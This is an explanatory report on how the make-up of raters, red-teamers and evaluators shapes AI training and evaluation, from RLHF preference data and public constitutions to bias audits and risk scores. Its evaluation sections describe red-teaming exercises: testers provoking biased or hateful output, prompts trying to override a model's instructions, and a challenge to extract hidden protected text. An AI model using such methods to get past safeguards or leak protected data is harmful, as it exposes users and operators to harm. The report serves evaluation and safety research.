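Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers. Next, developers pool the comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a second model that scores every answer. Finally, they train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

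The reward model usually assumes that

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted gap between the rewards is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A chatbot that simply maximizes reward will give A every time, although 40 raters preferred B.

Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. Let β be the strength of this penalty, and suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. After training, the ratio of A to B is (60/40)^(1/β). With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

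The reward gap doesn't show why the raters disagreed. Every rater might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, but in the second, a chatbot that always gives A gives the same 40% of its users the response they don't want every time.

Recruiting more varied raters may not change this. Suppose members of a minority prefer B and everyone else prefers A. If the minority supplies 10% of the ratings, the reward gap between A and B is ln(90/10), or about 2.20. If the developer recruits enough of them to supply 40%, the gap falls to 0.41, but a chatbot that only maximizes reward still gives A every time.

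Comparisons also hide when a rater would have been happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each answer as acceptable or not, instead of choosing one. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, but a method that picks a single winner would keep only one. In their example, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

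Chua and colleagues read this as evidence that picking one winner discards legitimate cultural perspectives. But their raters accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79% observed. So the result shows that the raters found most answers good enough, not that they saw the questions from different cultural perspectives.

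### Models trained on one group's ratings

Researchers can test whether it matters who gives the feedback by training the same model on ratings from different groups and comparing the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities: toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

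The questions all concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A small model without safety training wrote the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to respond as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. They wanted answers that people would judge differently, so the results don't show how often groups disagree about ordinary chatbot conversations.

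Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. Their tables show that the 18% is a difference in odds (the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite), not in scores or in the share of people who objected. If 50% of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds are 1. The odds for men are 18% lower, at 0.82, which corresponds to 45% of men agreeing. The last column of this table converts the other differences in the same way.

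| Groups compared | Quality | Change in odds | If 50% of the second group agree, share of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
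| Black and White raters | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

The paper's abstract gives the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The correct one is 27.1%.

These seven are the only clear differences among the 70 the researchers tested. They are unlikely to be due to chance, because each has a p-value of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result, on average, in 70 tests. The statistical model also accounted for how strict each rater was. Germans and Americans did not differ clearly on any of the five qualities.

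Members of the same group often disagreed. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from many conflicting opinions, whose average differs slightly from that of men's ratings.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each pair of groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness on scales from 0 to 1.

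Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences are 3 to 5 points out of 100. Each appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

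The last of these results seems odd, because Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers than White raters did. One possible explanation is that DPO learns from the contrast between better and worse answers, and a rater who finds most answers emotionally aware provides less contrast. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like White raters do. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but the researchers didn't ask Black or conservative users what they thought of the models trained on their own groups' ratings. The result therefore doesn't justify preferring White or liberal raters.

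The effects appeared in all seven models, but this provides less support than seven independent results would, because all the models learned from the same people. Only 138 of the participants were Black, and if those 138 were unusual, every model would have picked up their peculiarities. Researchers could check this by training models on two random samples from the same group. If those models also differ by 3 to 5 points, group membership is probably not the cause.

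### Several ratings of the same answer

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the ratings when people disagreed, which happened about 85% of the time. All the methods made the models less toxic than before training, but by very different amounts.

| Method | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
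| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The researchers conclude that disagreement is informative and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

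The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Averaging reduces each set of ratings to a single number, just as voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them all. When three raters use a five-point scale, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, the researchers' voting method picks one at random, while the average uses all three. This could explain why voting did hardly better than picking a rater at random.

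The methods also gave the models different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating provided about three times as many ratings as voting did, and requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the answers. The experiment is a good argument against throwing ratings away, but it doesn't show that the minority's views in particular made the models less toxic.

A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than a yes-or-no rating. When the researchers trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.139 more than group relative policy optimization. On these questions and models, a developer's choice of method had more effect than the choice between male and female raters.

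Raters also often disagree in ordinary preference data. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two public datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. Xu and colleagues ask developers to publish each rater's choice.

### Letting one group choose for everyone

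*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of people and topics. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They chose the topics themselves, although the researchers asked them for some conversations about their values and some about controversial matters. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

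A diverse group of raters also asks more varied questions. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. If only young men supply the messages, developers may never see how their chatbot handles some of the subjects that other users raise.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. The models' scores were also close, so a small change could move a model several places.

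In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 randomly drawn Americans choose the model they rated highest, then calculated how well it suited other people. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for the US population than when a representative sample chose. When only white people chose, the result tended to be better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the problem.

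When participants compared the most popular model with three others, they preferred it at most 45% of the time. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still liked one of the other models better more than half of the time. A more representative panel can pick a better compromise, but not a model that everyone prefers.

Before the conversations, participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed these descriptions and found requests for truthfulness in 49% of them, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted the chatbot to state unpopular views. They also disagreed about whether it should seem human and how strict its safety rules should be.

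A choice between two answers records none of these reasons. If one rater prefers an answer because it cites a source and another because it contradicts the experts, the reward model is trained on two identical votes. Some participants also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction they couldn't have expressed by choosing one of two answers.

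### Answers too similar to choose between

Raters can only choose among the answers they see, and those answers normally come from language models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the range of models' answers with the range of people's preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and tested 21 models on the same 60 everyday requests.

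For most of the requests, the researchers prepared three answers that differed along one of two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. Participants chose among these three and a standard answer from the model Llama 3.3.

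In every country, people's preferences covered both sides of both dimensions, with the average near the middle. Almost all the models' answers in English were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range, that is, at least as secular and as inclined to self-expression as the lowest model scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

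The study probably exaggerates how much people vary. Each participant saw only 20 of the 60 requests, so their score on one dimension is based on roughly seven choices and will vary partly by chance. The researchers scored each model on all the requests. The main analysis also left out the choices in which someone preferred the standard Llama answer. But neither problem explains why nearly all the models scored on the same side while people's scores centred on the middle.

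Some grieving users would want a chatbot to refer to their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If a religious rater sees four secular answers, the rater may pick the warmest, and the reward model learns to favor warmth. It gets no direct evidence of how much reward a religious answer deserves, because the rater never saw one. Adding a thousand religious raters would improve the developer's estimate of the value of warmth, but if they also saw only secular answers, the developer would still lack direct evidence about religious ones.

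When models produced four answers in the usual way, by independent random draws, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them represent diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either kind of value.

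They also tested what a chatbot could learn from each kind of answer set. In place of people, they used a language model that always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, as if every rater wanted the same thing. When the answers came from the usual method, fine-tuned chatbots moved hardly any closer to that value, even with PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned chatbots beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

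This is strong evidence that diverse raters are not enough, because the test still failed after replacing the raters with perfectly consistent ones. It doesn't show that the varied answers were good. A language model's idea of a traditional answer could be a stereotype, and religious raters might prefer something that none of the four answers offers.

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The comparisons came from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. Two thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

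### Who supplies the feedback

Early preference data came from far fewer raters. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, has 169,352 English-language comparisons by 115 people. Each person made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person with unusual taste could noticeably affect the reward model. Only one person rated each comparison, so it is impossible to tell unusual taste from a real difference between answers.

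Much less is known about the raters behind today's leading chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that, after 2022, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a laboratory's raters resemble its users or whether the raters' backgrounds affected the result.

AI companies have moved from general crowdworkers towards paid specialists for answers that a layperson can't judge, such as medical or legal advice. In one public example, 262 physicians helped to build OpenAI's HealthBench, although it is a test and not training data. Some newer projects also pay raters according to their qualifications. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour in 2023, while Community Alignment paid its raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and level of education. Companies disclose so little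 that nobody outside them knows how much of the feedback now comes from specialists.

Recruiting specialists as raters can increase cognitive diversity while reducing sociocultural diversity. A panel of lawyers, physicians and programmers has more specialist knowledge than a panel of general crowdworkers, but its members probably have more education and higher incomes than most users. This matters little when they check whether a contract clause is valid. But a law degree gives a rater no special insight into how a chatbot should talk about religion or poverty, and the panel's ratings may miss the preferences of people without degrees.

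Developers now label some comparisons with a language model's prediction of which answer a particular person would prefer, instead of asking a human rater. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) considered how to spend a limited budget for human labels when AI supplies the rest. Their method estimates where the AI predictions are least accurate and gives more weight to people whose preferences those predictions represent badly. A developer can also prioritize a chosen group, such as the intended users of an educational chatbot.

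With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, this method recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost by using only AI labels. But the "people" were written profiles with synthetic preferences, so the experiment tests how to divide a budget, not how well AI predicts real people's preferences. Language models have been poor at simulating individual crowdworkers' safety ratings, and a developer can find out whose ratings they predict wrongly only by asking some real people.

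### Principles written by the public

A developer can also have a language model judge answers by a list of written principles. Anthropic calls the list a constitution and the method Constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study of such methods, argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than thousands of crowdworkers' choices. It also discusses an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles.

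In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in AI, asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and place of residence. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public discussions, to vote on proposed rules, and could also add their own.

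In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues turned the contributions into a "Public" constitution. They trained one model with it and another with the "Standard" constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The two models did equally well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but the Public model was less biased on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. The researchers also found relatively little polarization among the participants.

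The experiment shows that a developer can use principles from the public without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because the two constitutions differed in wording and content as well as in who contributed to them. The experiment also included no comparison with a less varied group of 1,000 people, so the benefit of a representative sample is unknown.

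Participants had more freedom than the Pittsburgh food charity's stakeholders, who could only weigh factors that the researchers had chosen. But Huang and her colleagues still had to turn participants' statements into principles, which a language model then had to interpret. A principle might require truthful answers, for example, but PRISM's participants disagreed about whether truthfulness means citing sources, following experts or stating unpopular views.

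*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to majority rule, because the model is governed by principles that most participants support. A minority can propose a rule but can't get it adopted on its own. The process also covered only the United States, although people in many other countries use Anthropic's models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards a constitution with broader public participation.

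### Serving people who want different answers

Majority rule remains a problem as long as a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three other things a chatbot could do when people disagree. It could present the range of views people hold, adapt to a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population would.

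The choice matters even in the simple case where 60 of 100 users want A and 40 want B. A chatbot that always gives A satisfies 60% of users. One that randomly gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. The total is lower, but those who want B get it 40% of the time instead of never. A chatbot given each user's preference could satisfy everyone. Presenting both A and B would suit users who want an overview but annoy those who asked for a recommendation.

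A chatbot can also match the population's overall preferences but misjudge the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally sized groups, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A chatbot that swapped these percentages would still choose A half the time overall, as often as people do. A developer would have to test each group separately to notice the error.

Adapting to the user avoids this if the chatbot knows what the user wants. A user's age, gender or ethnicity is a poor guide, since people in the same group disagree so much. Asking users or learning from their choices is safer. But users have to know that they can say what they want, and some will ask for answers that harm other people, so the developer still has to decide which limits apply to everyone.

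Groups can also set the rules for their own model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Welcome to Community Models* describes a platform where communities write constitutions together and use them to create custom models. A religious community could have its chatbot mention faith when someone is grieving, even if most people in the country wouldn't want that. Members who disagree with their community would still be in the minority, but they could use a different model.

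## Evaluation: multicultural testing and the choice of measure

In red teaming, people test a chatbot before and after its release by trying to make it produce harmful or biased output. Most testers have looked for biases that matter in North America and Western Europe. In late 2024, Singapore's media development authority, IMDA, had people from nine Asian countries look for the biases of their own societies. It ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a New York non-profit, and published the results in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

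### Singapore's red teaming challenge

In November 2024, 54 people met in Singapore, six each from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Partner institutes in each country helped choose them. IMDA describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, but Japan's six belonged to two universities and three AI organizations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

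Each delegation tested in English and in a regional language: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese or Malay (used by both Malaysia and Singapore). Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December, when the organizers added Tamil. The models were Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Aya 23 8B from Cohere and SEA-LION from AI Singapore, which is built for Southeast Asian languages. All four developers had agreed to take part. Each country tested three of the four models, which were given code names.

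The participants also helped decide which biases to test for. In online workshops before the event, they gave examples of nine kinds of bias, and each country's experts then voted for the three that worried them most. India's experts added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's chose age because young people get less respect there. A vote among six people can overlook a country's smaller minorities. No country's experts put disability or sexual orientation in their top three, so neither became a separate category in the test.

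Testers had to behave like ordinary users and could send at most three messages per attempt. If they thought a reply was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason. An annotator then decided whether the reply was harmful, and flags the annotator accepted counted as successful findings. The table shows the results of the in-person event.

| Kind of bias | English: flagged | English: accepted | Regional languages: flagged | Regional languages: accepted |
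|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 218 | 47.2% | 352 | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 180 | 48.9% | 330 | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 207 | 55.6% | 298 | 63.8% |
| Social class and wealth | 145 | 46.2% | 281 | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 79 | 44.3% | 119 | 77.3% |
| All | 829 | 49.2% | 1,380 | 67.2% |

Some findings required local knowledge. A Singaporean tester asked for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matches local stereotypes about the three groups. A foreign tester could easily have missed this. Other findings involved stereotypes familiar anywhere, such as a Mandarin description of a typical weekend in which the father takes the children hiking and the mother cooks and cleans.

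### What the Singapore figures measure

Annotators accepted 55.6% of the replies that testers flagged as biased in response to English prompts about race, religion or ethnicity. IMDA describes this figure as the share of all such prompts that led to a biased answer, but testers had no reason to flag replies that seemed harmless, and IMDA does not report how many of those there were. The "success rates" therefore don't show how often a user would meet bias. If a tester reads 100 replies, flags ten and has five accepted, the success rate is 50%, although only 5% of the replies were biased.

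They are also weak evidence that the models were less safe in regional languages, although 69% of accepted findings were in those languages. Testers may have been more inventive in their own language. IMDA staff judged the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. IMDA's list of the 54 participants covers testers and annotators together, so these annotators probably came from the same delegations as the testers they were awarding points to. If the regional annotators had accepted only 49.2% of flags, as the IMDA staff did, regional languages would still have supplied 62% of the findings, because testers flagged so many more replies in them. Lenient annotation therefore can't fully explain the larger regional share, though testers' fluency might.

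Annotators found it hard to give a yes-or-no verdict on bias. One tester flagged a model as biased because it suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA doubts that the model deserved a penalty, since many people there look for a partner from their own region. Another complaint was that a list of visionary Indian social reformers contained only "Hindu-sounding names", but the list included B. R. Ambedkar, who left Hinduism for Buddhism. Some testers made a model choose between two groups, and it may have picked the one they mentioned first. Asking again with the order reversed would have shown whether it did.

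For anyone interested in diversity, the exercise's biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. IMDA did not give the same models and time to testers from elsewhere or to the staff who normally do such work. The prisoners' names make it plausible that local testers find things that others miss, but the exercise can't show how many. The delegations also represented their countries only loosely. The six members of India's delegation tested in Hindi, one of the country's many languages, and a panel of experts may miss slights about class that a cleaner or a farm worker would notice.

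### Later exercises

A joint test by government AI institutes avoided one of these problems by using the same questions in every language. Singapore's AI safety institute led the test, which covered two models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated about 700 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A language model judged the answers, and human annotators from the institutes checked them and made the final decisions.

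Safety in the other languages was within about 10% to 15% of the level in English. This is a fairer comparison than Singapore's, but most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again. A question written in English and translated into Malay can show whether a safeguard works in Malay, but it will seldom test for a prejudice that exists only in Malaysia. Testers have to choose between questions that are comparable across countries and questions that fit each country.

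Native speakers were also important for interpreting the models' answers. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. Someone counting refusals without knowing this could mistake a polite refusal for compliance.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint test that extended the approach to AI agents. Its English tasks were translated into eight languages and checked by native speakers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes its second challenge, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether applications leak protected data. Early results were uneven across languages. Participants succeeded by obtaining a particular piece of hidden text, so annotators no longer had to agree on what counts as harm.

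Where judgement is still necessary, cost pushes testers to use language models instead of human raters. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked only 3,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, or 5%. They agreed with the model reasonably well (Cohen's kappa of 0.64). *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) used no human raters.

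### Testers and raters from the group concerned

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, includes the comparison that Singapore lacked. In the study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it break a given rule. For two of the rules, against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group defined by race, gender or both, such as Black women. Testers from the target group made half of these attempts, and testers from outside it made the rest.

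Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. They normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people outside it. If the two raters disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave another judgment.

| Share of conversations | Members of the target group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Raters said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
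| Raters said the chatbot broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
| Testers made the chatbot break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Testers made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Members of the target group were more likely than outsiders to see hate speech, but they were not clearly better at provoking it. For the two rules together, the paper's table gives 45% for members and 39% for outsiders. The 39% can't be quite right, since it is lower than the outsiders' figure for either rule alone. The paper's text gives a different figure, 30%.

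Even the difference on hate speech may be less certain than it looks. The 286 raters each judged dozens of conversations, but the researchers compared the percentages as if every rating were independent. In the POPQUORN data on offensive comments, a similar difference between groups disappeared after accounting for how strict each rater was.

The written reasons are more informative. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't contradict a user's hateful statement. The two groups were partly looking for different faults, so a developer who wants to find both kinds needs both groups. Outsiders sometimes see more harm than members do. Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders rated posts about Black people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

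Weidinger and colleagues also argue that people targeted by hate speech should have priority in judging it. This claim is about who has the right to decide, so it does not depend on the ratings.

The instructions given to testers had a larger effect than who the testers were. The researchers sorted conversations from STAR and two earlier red teaming projects by topic. Racism and bias about gender or race made up 42% of the STAR sample, compared with 6% and 3% of the others, which gave their testers freer instructions. The projects differed in other ways too, but managers who want testers to cover a subject should probably start by including it in the instructions.

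Testing a model for prejudice against one's own group can also be distressing. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many employers and acquaintances consider graduates of these universities inferior. The participants used their experience of discrimination to find biased answers. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also felt empowered by protecting others. The researchers had screened out applicants with signs of trauma, so the strain on an unscreened group could be worse.

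All 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show that graduates of Seoul's universities would have found less. But it suggests a gap in Singapore's list of priorities. Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which South Koreans ranked discrimination based on university as the most severe kind, but the six South Korean experts chose gender, geography and physical appearance. Geography overlaps with the prejudice against regional universities, but a tester who thinks of geography as regional pride or rivalry may never ask about degrees.

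### Who chooses the measure of success

People can take part in a test without deciding what it measures. In the joint test of ten languages, Kenyan annotators judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies this as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test independently. The label is a little harsh, since the institutes discussed the kinds of harm together and, according to Vij and colleagues, these discussions led to a new category for answers that fitted neither existing verdict. But Singapore built the tools that turned the discussions into scores. The physicians who wrote the criteria for HealthBench had more influence over what counted as a good answer.

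The choice of measure can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose an employer hired five of ten applicants, and two models try to predict which ones. Model 1 predicts four hires, all correctly. Model 2 predicts seven, including all five people who were hired.

| Measure | Calculation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions / all applicants | 90% | 80% |
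| Precision | Correctly predicted hires / all predicted hires | 100% | 71% |
| Sensitivity | Correctly predicted hires / all actual hires | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | Correctly predicted rejections / all actual rejections | 100% | 60% |

An employer with little time for interviews would prefer model 1, while a qualified applicant who fears being overlooked would prefer model 2. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked whether such preferences vary with people's demographics. In December 2022 they showed 837 US crowdworkers pairs of imaginary models for a job-matching website. Each pair came with ten applicants' race (Black or White), level of expertise and actual result, and the crowdworkers chose the model they thought was better in 20 pairs.

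From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to the four measures in the table and to three measures of fairness. The first fairness measure compares the shares of Black and White applicants whom the model predicts will be hired. The second makes the same comparison among applicants who really were hired. The third, which the researchers call counterfactual fairness, is the share of all applicants who are both highly qualified and predicted to be hired. The term normally means that the prediction would stay the same if the applicant's race were different.

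The participants fell into five clusters. The two largest, with 377 and 368 people, showed no particular interest in the fairness measures. The first favoured specificity over precision and the second did the reverse. Three small clusters, with 41, 29 and 22 people, had distinct views on fairness, which differed from cluster to cluster.

The two large clusters probably differ less than they seem to. Each imaginary model was wrong about at most two applicants. With so few errors, and at least two actual hires, precision and specificity never rank two models in opposite orders, because a wrongly predicted hire lowers both. Participants therefore never had to choose between the two measures, and the opposite weights may reflect how the statistical method assigned weight to correlated measures.

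Neither gender nor political party was clearly associated with any cluster. The two large clusters had much the same demographic make-up as the whole sample, and associations appeared only in the small ones. In the cluster of 41, 56% had more than five years of programming experience, compared with 35% of all participants. In the cluster of 22, 64% had high incomes, compared with 33% overall. Differences this large would seldom arise by chance in a single comparison, but the researchers made 40 comparisons, which makes chance differences more likely. The link with race is weaker. In another cluster, six of the 29 people were not white, compared with an expected three or so, and chance would produce six or more about 9% of the time.

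The sample was also unusual, in that almost 95% of the participants said they had developed a machine learning model and 89% were white. Yokota and Nakao sensibly recommend recruiting evaluators with varied incomes and programming experience, but their data give little reason to expect that balancing a panel by gender would change which measure it prefers.

The study is stronger evidence against a simple vote. The two large clusters contained 89% of the participants, so a majority vote would give fairness little weight, regardless of who the other 11% were. As with Amsterdam's competing measures of fairness, the participants could only weigh the options they were given. Most of the seven measures treat the employer's past decisions as correct, so an applicant who thought those decisions had been racist had no way to say so.

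### Gender Shades

The most famous example of a tester's identity making a difference predates these exercises. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

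*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that commercial gender classifiers had error rates of no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The first figure is for Face++ and the second for IBM, but the gap within each product was also large. Microsoft's classifier was right about 93.7% of all the faces but wrong about 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. A customer who saw only the overall accuracy would have missed this, so the choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of photographs.

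The companies improved their products quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been part of the first test, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products earlier. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender prediction.

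Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate had hardly any. Some algorithms from Asian developers did about as well on Asian faces as on white ones. NIST suggested that more varied training data might be the reason, so the result is not clear evidence that the developers' own backgrounds mattered. In December 2025 the UK Home Office acknowledged that the police's face-search software was more likely to return false matches for some groups. Tests had found more false matches for Black and Asian people at certain settings.

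Buolamwini's case shows that personal experience can lead a researcher to a fault that companies with far more money have missed or ignored. It doesn't show how often this happens, because researchers who shared her background and found nothing are not widely known. Many other dark-skinned people must have had trouble with such software, but she also had the training needed to measure the problem. Once she and Gebru had designed the test, anyone could have run it and obtained the same percentages.

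This may explain why the testers' own group made no clear difference in STAR. Its instructions specified which group each tester should target, while Buolamwini had to think of the question herself.

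## Deployment: judges and risk scores

Even after a system has passed its tests, its effect depends on the people who use it, who may treat the same score differently. In 2011, the Kentucky legislature recommended that judges release most defendants without money bail, depending on a risk score. Court records show that white defendants gained almost twice as much from this as Black defendants did, mainly because judges in counties with many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

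### The score and the recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must pay bail first. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions to calculate the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The state's pretrial agency had built the checklist by fitting a regression model to past cases, so it is a very simple system that learns from data.

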